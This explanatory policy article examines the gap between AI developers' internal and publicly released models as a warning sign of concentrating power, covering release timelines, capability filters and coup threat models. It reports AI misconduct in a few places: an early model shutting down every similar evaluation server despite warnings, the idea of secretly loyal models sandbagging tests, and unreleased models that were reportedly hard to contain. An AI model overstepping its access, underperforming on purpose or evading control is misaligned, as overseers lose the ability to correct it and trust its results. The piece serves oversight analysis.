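# The Gap Between Internal and Public AI Capabilities as a Sign of Concentrating Power

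## What is the gap between internal and public AI models?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build AI models and sell access to them. Before customers can use a new model, the company's staff use it, often for weeks or months, to write software, run experiments and help build the next model. Some models never go on sale. As a result, the best model inside such a company is usually better than the best one it offers to ordinary customers. This difference is the internal-public gap.

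The gap matters most for frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. One proposal is to track the gap across the industry, on the theory that a widening gap may be an early sign of power concentrating in a company or a government.

Internal deployment means that the organisation that built a model uses it for real work, not only for testing. General release is when any ordinary customer can use the model. A restricted release sometimes comes between the two, with the developer or a government choosing who gets access.

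### From training to general release

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, is a good example because Anthropic published dates and procedures that developers usually keep private.

Training adjusts a model's weights, the huge set of numbers inside it, first on a large amount of text and then on narrower material that turns the model into an assistant. Engineers save copies along the way, called snapshots. At this stage, the people with access to the model are those who train and test it.

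Anthropic had let staff use snapshots of earlier models as soon as results from tests run during training looked acceptable. The jump in capability with Mythos Preview worried the company enough to add a step. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), a technical and safety document published by Anthropic, only a small testing group could use the model for 24 hours. Specialists ran about a dozen quick assessments, looking for signs that the model might act against the company from inside its own systems. One assessment replayed a week of real coding requests from staff. Research leadership then lifted the block on wider internal use.

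Widespread internal use began on 24 February 2026, while testing continued. Anthropic gave the model to outside groups, including government organisations, to test for dangerous abilities, and some external pilot users tried early versions. Internal use also served as a form of testing. Anthropic concedes that the 24-hour review missed the most worrying behaviour, which emerged only once staff were using the model in earnest.

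Six weeks later, on 7 April, Anthropic released Mythos Preview to a limited set of organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. This was largely why the company decided against a general release, though the public could read about the model.

The public had to wait for the successor, which Anthropic launched on 9 June in two configurations after staff had already used it extensively. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the two have the same weights. Fable 5 has extra safeguards and was released to the general public, while Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards lifted and went to vetted partners.

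Access to a model can be withdrawn even after general release. On 12 June the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 over export-control concerns, and customers began to regain access only on 1 July, according to *Fable 5 returns* (The News International, 2026). *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the controls also covered Mythos 5.

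Internal access can also extend to a few people or to many. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes access for a whole company, for chosen teams, and for a handful of leaders, or in the extreme case the chief executive alone. It adds that other AI systems may be users too. Anthropic gave staff wide access to Mythos Preview. If it had reserved the model for executives, far fewer people would have been able to notice what those executives did with it.

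### Size and duration

The size of the gap is the difference in measured capability between the internal and the public model on the same date. Its duration is the time between a developer reaching a level of capability internally and the public getting access to it.

Suppose a phone maker's engineers carry a prototype that takes sharp pictures in near darkness. The size of the gap is how much better those pictures are than the ones from a phone the company sells today. The duration is how long customers wait before they can buy a phone that does as well, even if it's a different model. Ordinary customers never got Mythos Preview, but for most tasks they got something comparable when Fable 5 came out, fifteen weeks after Anthropic's staff had started working with an early version. They were still waiting for comparable cybersecurity capabilities, because safeguards limit Fable 5 in that area.

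The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) points out in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that when progress speeds up, the same delay in months leaves a larger difference in capability. If a developer held back every model for exactly three months, its customers would still fall further behind as progress sped up.

Neither quantity measures how far a company is ahead of everyone else, which is its exclusive lead. A company's internal models may be months ahead of its public products and still have no capability that a competitor lacks.

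### Why an internal model can do more than its public namesake

Comparing a company's newest unreleased model with its newest released one doesn't capture the whole gap, because the company can also run a stronger version of a model it already sells. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts as internal use both unreleased models and company-only versions of public ones that have enhanced capabilities, expanded access or weaker safety filters.

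Filters alone can create a capability gap between models, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 runs with automatic detectors for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building frontier models, or copying Fable 5 by training another model on its answers. When a detector triggers in Anthropic's apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. On tests of cyberattack skills, Mythos 5 scores far higher than Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8. When the detectors don't trigger, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 perform about equally well.

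Anthropic says its detector for frontier AI development is meant to avoid speeding up other developers who may lack adequate safeguards. A customer who asks Fable 5 for help with the systems used to train a frontier model gets a response from Opus 4.8 instead, while Anthropic's own researchers use Mythos 5 in their work. The gap is therefore deliberate in AI research, where a better model can help to make the next one.

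A helpful-only model lacks the refusals and filters of the public version, so it complies with harmful requests as readily as with harmless ones. Developers have a good reason to make such models, since testers learn little about how much a model could help someone build a weapon if it refuses to discuss pathogens. Anthropic's testers used one for part of their biology trials of Mythos 5, though even that version held back on a small fraction of tasks. Stix and colleagues worry that if a helpful-only model powers a company's everyday tools, staff can use abilities that the public product doesn't have.

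Computing power matters because a model usually does better when it works longer on a problem or runs as many copies at once. There are exceptions, such as Vending-Bench, a simulated business on which Fable 5 did best at its "high" effort setting rather than the maximum. Customers pay for this computing power and face limits on how much they can use. When Fable 5 returned in July, subscribers on the main plans could spend at most half of their weekly allowance on it, and after a week they had to buy credits. Stix and colleagues note that employees can draw on the company's own massive clusters of chips.

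The gap also includes tools and permissions. In *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), an essay for the online publication AI Frontiers, Delaney and Acharya mention that Google trained a coding assistant, Gemini for Google, on private data and keeps it for internal use by its engineers. Delaney and colleagues write that internal models often have access to training infrastructure, model weights, security controls and private code. Stix and colleagues could only speculate about such permissions in 2025 because there was no public evidence. Anthropic has since published some. A researcher asked an early version of Mythos Preview to end one evaluation on a server, and the model took down all similar evaluations, for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. A customer's copy could not have done this because it would have had no access to the server.

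### A reading of the whole industry

Most AI tests assess one model, for example on whether it can find a software flaw or plan a laboratory procedure. An ecosystem-level indicator is measured across companies and over time. Testing one model is like a job interview, which can show a lot about one applicant but isn't a way to judge the labour market. An ecosystem-level indicator is more like the unemployment rate, which means little without several months of figures to compare.

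The gap between internal and public models is meant as a sign of concentrating power. A single comparison of Mythos 5 with Fable 5 mostly shows how Anthropic set its filters one summer. Measuring whether the gap is widening among developers in general requires comparable figures from several of them at regular intervals.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has shown that something like this is possible. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR assessed companies instead of single models, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of when models are released. It examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission, and deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between the companies on capability.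 The report gives no figure for the gap between internal and public models.

Kwon and Casper (2026) observe in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that outsiders without that access cannot reliably determine which systems a company uses internally, what those systems can do, or whether staff follow the stated safety procedures.

The indicator is meant as a warning that a company, or a government with privileged access to its models, is gaining abilities that outsiders cannot use or observe. If the gap keeps growing, the few people who control the best models may acquire economic or political power faster than anyone else can notice and respond.

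### Where the idea came from

Concern about unreleased models predates the proposal to measure the gap. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, a policy writer, called on AI companies to tell the public when they first see a major new capability in a model, even if the model is still in development.

In a long April 2025 paper on internal deployment, Stix and colleagues argued that companies might cut back on releases to stay ahead of competitors, use their best models to automate AI research, and so gain enough power to threaten democratic institutions without anyone outside detecting it. They acknowledged that their evidence of companies already holding models back was thin. They had only a few examples, such as the six months OpenAI had GPT-4 internally before releasing it.

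Delaney and Acharya's essay followed that August. They wrote that the gap between internal and public capabilities could widen and that some important systems might never reach the public. They worried mainly about theft or sabotage of what they regarded as America's greatest technological advantage, rather than about concentration of power. They also thought the delay before public release could serve as an "adaptation buffer", giving defenders time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers had equally good models. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview the next spring followed much the same principle.

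By the autumn of 2026, the argument had spread well beyond specialists. In early November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but the published version included a chart of internal and public models. In *If it's not safe for the public*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Brinton used the chart to work out the company's average gap between internal and public models, and argued that developers should use only publicly released models for their internal research.

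Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November, the day of Brinton's post, that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. People at the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal permanently. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Mills relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources and did not quantify the gap between the internal and public models. Some of the unreleased models' capabilities are publicly known. An Anthropic mathematician used one of the models to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

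Patel's essay, published on 2 December, responded to a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei had suggested that developers be required to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a new model to help develop a more capable one. Patel wanted them to release the model to the public for at least 90 days before using it that way. He expects the gap to grow in both months and capability if nothing is done, and one of his reasons for closing it is the concentration of power inside the leading AI company.

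## Why might a widening gap mean that power is concentrating?

The argument that a widening gap is a warning sign depends on a sequence of events. A company builds a model that is unusually good at things that help people gain power, and keeps it for internal use. The model speeds up the company's research, so its next model arrives sooner and its lead grows. Outsiders don't see how large the lead is, or see it too late to respond. The company, or a few people inside it, then use the lead to escape the control of courts, regulators and voters. If any of these steps doesn't happen, a wide gap may have a much less alarming explanation.

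### Exclusive access to powerful abilities

*AI-Enabled Coups*, published in April 2025 by the research institute Forethought, sets out much of this argument. In it, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a country. They consider models that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence, and acknowledge that these abilities were far beyond any model of the time.

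Such AI could make a coup easier in several ways. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only them, or someone could build AI systems with hidden loyalties. Both plans need AI working in the army or the government. A third danger, which the report calls exclusive access, needs only a very strong model that most people can't use. Of the three, this is the one the internal-public gap might reveal.

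Exclusive access to AI is harmful because it gives one side an advantage over the other. If everybody had equally good AI, anyone plotting to take power would face opponents whose AI was just as good at strategy and hacking. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives the example of an executive coup, in which an elected leader dismantles the checks on his own power one at a time by packing the courts and the legislature with loyalists. His opponents push back, and the struggle can last for years. A leader who had powerful AI and could deny it to them would have an edge throughout.

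Forethought expects access to narrow both among companies and inside them. Among companies, the cost of developing a leading model was growing about 2.5 times a year, so fewer and fewer organisations could afford to build one. The first company to automate its research might leave the others behind, and a government might merge competing projects into one. A company with a long enough lead could defend it by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging their work. However, the number of groups training the most expensive models had risen. In the data that the report cites, four groups had trained such models between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty had done so since.

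Many employees at an AI company can use its best model today because they need it for their work. They would no longer need it if AI took over the research. The company would also have good reason to restrict a model with dangerous abilities, but a chief executive could insist on an exemption and direct more computing power to his own projects. The internal-public gap doesn't measure how access or computing power is distributed inside the company, so it would stay the same if the number of people using the internal model fell from five thousand to five.

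A few people with a better model could take control by having AI design and build autonomous weapons, with no human workforce to raise the alarm, or by hacking into autonomous weapons that the state already has. More slowly, they could use AI for propaganda, political strategy and finding weak points in a constitution. They may need less force than it seems. In the AXRP interview, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side, so plotters with a tenth of an army can succeed if they capture the radio station, announce that they have won and nobody contradicts them.

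Some of these abilities have advanced further than others, most clearly cyber offence. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its "critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at this level may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI sold Astra to ordinary customers from September 2026 but kept its strongest cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers. This and Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview show that developers do hold back an ability that would be useful for seizing power. Both companies did so to prevent attacks, and neither had exclusive access, because they shared the ability with some outsiders.

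The evidence is weaker for strategy and persuasion. Forethought admits it isn't clear how much better than humans AI will become at political campaigning or deal-making. If the advantage is modest, a politician with a secret model might do little better than one with a good team of advisers.

### Why a company would hold its best model back

A company that sells a model also sells it to competitors, who can use it to catch up if it is good at AI research. Delaney and colleagues expect this to make developers more reluctant to release models that materially speed up research, which would widen the gap. Stix and colleagues think the income from selling access could become small compared with what a company might gain by using the equivalent of millions of AI researchers itself. A company that believed the first to reach human-level AI would win the whole market might also hide its progress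 so that its rivals don't work harder.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including staff of leading AI companies. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Twenty gave clear answers about what companies would do with models that meaningfully accelerate AI research. Ten of them expected companies to keep the models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on government action.

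Competition was the most common reason interviewees gave for expecting secrecy, mentioned in 12 interviews. Ten interviewees mentioned computing power, because a chip used to answer customers' questions can't run experiments at the same time. One suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries. Six mentioned security, including the risk of distillation, in which another developer trains a cheaper model on a better model's answers.

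Money was also the main reason for expecting release. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that AI companies need to raise another $20 billion every year, and that investors want to see revenue growing. Others thought the government would step in if a company kept such a model to itself, and one imagined the FBI raiding the company. Only 25 of the 182 invited researchers accepted, so the sample is small and probably tilted towards people who take the subject seriously. Still, several predicted that companies could keep a model to themselves and sell a weaker version, and that has held up well. Anthropic did something close to this with Fable 5's filters, and OpenAI did it with Astra's cyber abilities.

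### How a lead could feed itself

Unlike an ordinary trade secret, an AI company's best model might help the company invent the next one, whereas having a better drug doesn't make a drug company better at inventing drugs. If the model helps researchers write code, run experiments and analyse results, the next model comes sooner, helps them more, and so on. The extreme version of this process is called recursive self-improvement or an intelligence explosion, but a much milder version would be enough to widen a lead.

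Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, start at the same point, but Alder's internal models make its research 1.5 times as fast as Birch's. After a year, Alder has made 18 months of progress at Birch's pace, so it is six months ahead. If nothing changes, it will be a year ahead after two years. Stix and colleagues cite a forecast of a similar speed-up, in which Daniel Kokotajlo and others predicted that AI would make algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster by early 2026.

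The result assumes that Birch gets no help from AI of its own, learns nothing from Alder and can't use Alder's products. It also assumes that the speed-up applies to all of Alder's research and stays the same all year. Relaxing these assumptions one at a time changes the result a lot.

| What changes | Calculation | Alder's lead after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 × (1.5 − 1) | 6 months |
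| Birch's own internal models make it 1.4 times as fast | 12 × (1.5 − 1.4) | 1.2 months |
| Half of Alder's research time goes on waiting for chips, which AI can't shorten | overall speed is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 1.5) = 1.2, and 12 × (1.2 − 1) | 2.4 months |
| Each month Birch makes up a tenth of the lead from papers, new hires and leaks | each month's lead is 0.9 × the last one + 0.5 | about 3.6 months, with a ceiling of 5 |
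| Birch can use each of Alder's models three months after Alder's staff | 3 × (1.5 − 1), then equal speeds | 1.5 months |

The last row connects the internal-public gap to a lead over rivals. When Birch can buy whatever Alder's researchers were using three months ago, Alder's lead is the delay multiplied by Alder's extra speed. Doubling the delay to six months doubles the lead to three months. This calculation holds only if Birch can use the public model for AI research, and the filter on Fable 5 exists partly to prevent that.

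The example could also be too cautious, because it keeps the speed-up constant. If better models raised Alder's speed from 1.5 in the first year to 2 in the second, while Birch kept its old pace, the lead would grow by six months and then by twelve. Stix and colleagues work through a similar case. They start from an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model of a given quality to a third each year, and suppose that AI raises this improvement from threefold to ninefold. Two threefold improvements make a ninefold one, so a company would make a year's worth of progress in six months. They call this tripling the rate, but it corresponds to Alder working at twice the normal speed. Three times the speed would mean a 27-fold improvement each year.

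Forethought cites a more dramatic estimate by Davidson, who gave a 40 per cent chance that better software alone would bring as much progress as three ordinary years in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. A company four months ahead would then have roughly the advantage that ChatGPT had over GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to stay on topic for a page. This is one researcher's forecast about a situation that had not yet arisen, and the number could be far off.

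The main force against this concentration is diffusion, the spread of capabilities to other groups. According to the same Forethought report, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance was falling about threefold a year, so less wealthy groups could often match a leading model one or two years later. A lead therefore lasts only if the leader advances faster than its competitors can copy it.

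Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote on X on 5 September 2026, within days of Astra's launch, that the model was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". He added that productivity had jumped so much that OpenAI had brought some plans forward by six months, from the middle of 2027 to its DevDay conference. The newsletter essay *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reproduces the whole post.

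Sottiaux was well placed to know, but he was also promoting a new product, and he gave no measurements. Unlike the six months in the toy example, his six months referred to product release dates, compared with OpenAI's own earlier plans. If Anthropic or Google had brought their plans forward by as much, OpenAI would have gained no time on them. The products also hadn't shipped yet, and OpenAI says its staff had Astra "weeks before launch", so much of the promised saving was still to come. Attempts to measure how much AI speeds up research are firmer evidence, though they also have problems.

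Liberty asks whether a company's private lead grows faster than its advances spread to competitors. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which its agents had found using an unreleased model significantly more capable than Astra. Competitors who had just got access to Astra were already a model behind again. Liberty notes that Astra may not have helped to build its successor, since the timing might not fit. The essay also argues that a company has to be good at using a model. A slightly weaker model built into all of a company's work may be worth more than a stronger one it has barely begun to use, and the gap between models would not show this.

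### Growth that outsiders can't see or stop

If a company pulled far ahead in public, governments would have a chance to respond. Stix and colleagues worry that this chance might never come, arguing that power gained through an intelligence explosion inside a company could be both undetected and unconstrained.

A widening gap could go undetected because most of the progress might come from software. Until now, outsiders have followed AI development partly by watching companies buy chips and build data centres. They would see no such sign if a company made its models much better with the chips it already had. A satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show whether the machines are being used to serve customers or to design the next model.

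A company's growing power could go unconstrained because the usual checks on companies work at human speed. AI workers can be copied, don't sleep and can't strike. Stix and colleagues suggest that a company with enough of them could outcompete human businesses in almost any industry it chose to enter. Regulators usually write rules after a problem has appeared, and trade unions have little leverage over an employer that hardly needs employees. The people involved need not start with bad intentions. In one scenario from Stix and colleagues, an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to a new model for ordinary reasons and only gradually begin to use it for their own ends.

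Total secrecy would be hard to keep up. Some of the researchers that Field and colleagues interviewed expected employees to leak major advances and companies to boast about them. Events in 2026 partly support this, since journalists learned from staff that OpenAI and Anthropic had much stronger unreleased models, and OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result itself. But people who hear a rumour that a better model exists still know little about how much better it is or what its owner does with it. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper list the ways the public learns about released products: users report problems, researchers run tests, journalists investigate and competitors look for faults. They find no equivalent for a model that is kept inside the company.

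Publishing a figure for the gap regularly could partly address this problem if companies report honestly, but those with the most to hide would have the most reason to report a small gap. Forethought suggests that leaders could instruct a secretly loyal model to underperform on tests, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. The indicator is therefore better at detecting a gradual, unintended concentration of power than a conspiracy.

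### A lead over the public and a lead over rivals

The strongest objection to the indicator is that it compares a company's internal models with public models rather than with its competitors' internal models. If a company's internal model is a year ahead of anything on sale, the internal-public gap is a year whether its competitors have nothing close or four of them have internal models that are just as capable. The company has a unique advantage only in the first case.

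Forethought considers the danger of a coup significantly higher when there is only one leading project, because nobody outside that project would have the technical skill to check its systems for hidden loyalties, and the army and the government would have to depend on it for their AI. With five comparable companies, a government could ask one to examine another's work, or buy from several so that no single supplier could sabotage everything.

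Astra shows how much the two kinds of lead can differ. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) collected its launch scores from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. On the firm's index of general ability, Astra scored 61, the same as OpenAI's previous model and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Meta's newly released Muse Spark 1.3 also scored higher than Astra. OpenAI's staff had spent weeks using a model that their customers couldn't, yet at least one competitor's released model beat it overall. On coding, Astra scored two points above its predecessor. Either the general index misses the abilities that made Sottiaux's colleagues so productive, or his post overstated their value. Either way, this isn't evidence that OpenAI was ahead of the whole industry.

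The indicator can also miss concentrated power. A company that released every model on the day it finished training would have no gap, but it could still be two years ahead of everyone else, and it would still decide what the model may do and how much computing each customer gets. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) accounts for this by counting a model as internally deployed if the developer gives it privileged tasks, even if customers can use the same model. On that view, insiders could misuse a model, or use it to gather power, without having a secret version.

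Defenders of the indicator can reasonably reply that voters, judges and officials also need to keep up with AI companies in order to hold them to account. Suppose all five companies in the second industry move twice as fast as before. None gains on the others, but all of them get further ahead of the people who oversee them. A regulator whose staff use last year's public models would have to assess five companies that use next year's. Competition between the companies may keep prices down without narrowing this gap, and all five might lobby against the same law. Forethought accepts that a serious risk remains with several equally capable companies, because an executive at any of them, or a senior official with access, could still exploit the company's position.

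The reply succeeds, but it changes what the gap indicates. A gap that widens across the industry is a reason to think that AI companies as a group are gaining power relative to the institutions that oversee them. It is weak evidence about whether one company is about to dominate the rest. To judge that, somebody would have to estimate each company's exclusive lead. A group of equals is also a less stable threat than a single leader. Its members have reasons to report each other's misconduct and hire each other's disillusioned staff, and a government threatened by one of them could turn to the others. These checks weaken if the companies can't see what the others are doing, and they could fail altogether if a single government had privileged access to all of the models.

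### From commercial advantage to political power

Even a real lead over everyone else is only an advantage, and most advantages are legal and ordinary. If OpenAI ships a product six months early because its engineers had a better tool, customers may benefit and competitors may lose money. Customers can still leave, shareholders can replace the management, and courts can enforce competition law. Power becomes illegitimate when the people who hold it can override or evade such checks.

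*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could cause catastrophe, similarly argues that anyone who warns about concentrated power must show not only that a few organisations have most of the influence, but also how that influence becomes harmful and why the means of correcting it fail. Spreading the same abilities widely isn't necessarily safe either, because someone then has to monitor far more users.

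The draft rules at the end of the Forethought report give a more concrete idea of where the line might be. Under these rules, a company's AI should not help executives undermine their own board's oversight. Nobody should use it to hack into governments, other AI developers or the organisations that inspect them. Private companies should not research weapons that could enable a coup unless the government supervises the work. An investigator could look for each of these acts in records of how people used a model. The size of the gap shows only how much the model might have helped, and a company could break or keep all three rules whether its gap is small or large.

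In some cases the line is hard to draw. Stix and colleagues describe how a government might come to rely on a company's AI for intelligence analysis and strategic advice until officials could hardly make decisions without it, though nobody had planned to take power. Forethought mentions a company that keeps a monopoly on the best AI, grows faster than the rest of the economy for years and ends up owning most of the economy's assets. The company might never break a law or threaten anyone, and every step would look like ordinary commercial success. By the time voters objected, their government might lack the means to respond.

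## How large has the gap been, and is it growing?

For the models with usable dates, the public has waited between a few weeks and about seven months for access. These waits haven't grown steadily longer, and the size of the gap has gone up and down with each release. The strongest claim that the gap is now unusually large comes from anonymous employees who gave no figures.

Developers rarely announce when their staff start using a model, so outsiders usually have to measure the gap from a later event, such as when an outside tester gets access or when the company announces a result from an unreleased model. This gives a minimum length for the gap. Measuring from the end of training can overstate it, because engineers may spend weeks refining and testing a model before anyone relies on it for real work.

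### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, after what it described as six months of safety research, risk assessment and iteration. According to an OpenAI document quoted by the blogger miclchen in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the company began recruiting outside experts to test the model in August 2022, the month the main training run ended and about seven months before launch. Both figures could overstate the gap in the strict sense, since people testing a model aren't necessarily using it for their work.

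The next clue, from Anthropic, is much vaguer. In January 2025 Dario Amodei said that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic had released two versions under that name, in June and October 2024, and he didn't specify which he meant. Training finished two to five months before release if he meant the first version, or six to nine months if he meant the second.

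The exact dates for GPT-5 show when METR had access to the model, not when OpenAI's staff did. METR received a first version on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the model's release on 7 August. It evaluated the model for three weeks and gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August. Delaney and colleagues cite the three weeks as a sign of how short the internal period had become, though they acknowledge in a note that OpenAI may have been testing the model for longer. It almost certainly had been, because OpenAI needed a working model before it could send one to METR.

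GPT-5 also wasn't OpenAI's best model that summer, at least in mathematics. Another of its models had reached gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Three weeks after GPT-5's launch, Delaney and Acharya wrote in AI Frontiers that OpenAI would not release the olympiad model for months. Field and colleagues instead describe it as a version of GPT-5, so it is unclear from these accounts whether it was a separate model. Neither account identifies a later product with the same ability, so they provide a rough start date for this gap but no end date.

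### When did the Mythos Preview gap end?

The best-documented gap began on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic gave its staff wide access to Claude Mythos Preview. Delaney and colleagues, writing that April, counted at least six weeks until the public announcement, which came 42 days later, on 7 April. The announcement brought only a restricted release, so ordinary customers had to wait longer for a comparable model.

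Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, Fortune). Anthropic told partners who already had Mythos Preview that they would find Mythos 5 comparable or somewhat stronger in most cases. Fable 5 matches Mythos 5 unless its filters trigger, and in early data more than 95 per cent of sessions triggered no filters. For most purposes, the public therefore caught up with Mythos Preview after 105 days, two and a half times as long as the gap measured to that model's announcement.

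Export controls then interrupted access to Fable 5 from 12 June until 1 July, when customers began to get it back. Someone who cares about lasting access could reasonably use 1 July instead.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since 24 February |
|---|---|---|
| Partners got Mythos Preview and the public learned about it | 7 April | 42 |
| Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale | 9 June | 105 |
| Customers began to regain access to Fable 5 | 1 July | 127 |

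The first figure measures how long the model was kept secret from the public, and the other two measure how long the public went without something as good. The 42-day figure fits the worry that nobody outside can respond to a new ability, but it is much too low if the worry is that insiders have better tools than everyone else.

None of the three dates works for cybersecurity. In late May, Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported that the coming models would be comparable to Mythos in cyber capabilities. Fable 5 came out twelve days after Anthropic announced its plans, with filters that kept it about level with Claude Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 did modestly better on those tasks than Mythos Preview. Fable 5's filters also sent most biology and chemistry requests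 to Opus 4.8.

By the day of the launch, Anthropic's staff had already used Mythos 5 extensively, and within 36 days after it they had something even better. The public took 105 days to reach one fixed level of capability, but the gap between the company's best model and its best public model may never have closed during that time.

### Model 2

The better model was one that Anthropic calls Model 2. The company disclosed it on 14 August in its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers events up to 15 July. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statements that staff were using Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, for work by AI agents and for generating data, and that it had no current plans to release Model 2 externally. The company told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release,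 and that Model 2 was one of them.

Anthropic gave two measurements of Model 2's improvement, and they suggest gaps of quite different sizes. The first comes from the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score for general ability. Model 2 scored about 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz equates this to about a month of progress. In *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (2026), the Chinese business journalist 吕倩 (Lü Qian) reports that the error bars were wide and that the step was smaller than the one from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.

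The second measurement is CoBench, which asks a model to find the root causes of 449 real problems from Anthropic's own research. Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent. Anthropic estimates that a model able to replace its technical staff would score at least 85 per cent, so Model 2's score is more than a third of the way from Mythos 5's score to that threshold.

CoBench is more relevant to AI research than the general index, which Mowshowitz suspects understates Model 2 because Anthropic didn't bother to give an internal tool a full range of general skills. He also presumes that Model 2 was several ordinary releases ahead for internal work, because Anthropic chose to compare it with the very large step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. That inference is weak, because Anthropic made the comparison to say that Model 2's improvement was smaller. This sets only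 an upper limit, and the actual improvement could be far below it.

Mythos Preview scored 54.8 per cent on CoBench, higher than its successor, Mythos 5. If the models attempted each problem once, chance could easily produce a difference of four or five points on a test of this length, but is unlikely to produce one of twelve. So Mythos 5 may have been no worse than Mythos Preview at research problems, but nothing in these results suggests it was better. Because Fable 5 has a filter on frontier AI development, the public may still not have had a model as good as Mythos Preview for that work on 9 June.

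Anthropic hasn't said when staff started using Model 2, although Mowshowitz notes that its internal deployment was at first limited to places with better controls. The *Risk Report* also mentions a Model 1, roughly as capable as the Mythos models, which Anthropic didn't expect to deploy widely, internally or externally. A model like that doesn't widen the gap, even if the public never gets to use it.

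### Astra and the autumn of 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a shorter known wait. On the day Anthropic published its *Risk Report*, Axios mentioned that OpenAI was slowing Astra's release because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*. The wait was therefore at least 20 days, and the true figure is higher because OpenAI must have tested the model before Axios reported its concern.

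Five days after Astra's launch, OpenAI published a Navier–Stokes solution obtained with a stronger model, which it must also have been running for some time before publication.

OpenAI had planned to release another version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it because it fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It is unclear whether staff kept using the shelved version in the meantime. This matters for the count because a model that nobody uses doesn't give the company an advantage over its customers.

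In late November, the sources who told Mills that OpenAI and Anthropic had far more powerful unreleased models said the companies had delayed release because they struggled to make the models safe enough. The sources said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. But Mills reports that the models had not surpassed people at nearly everything.

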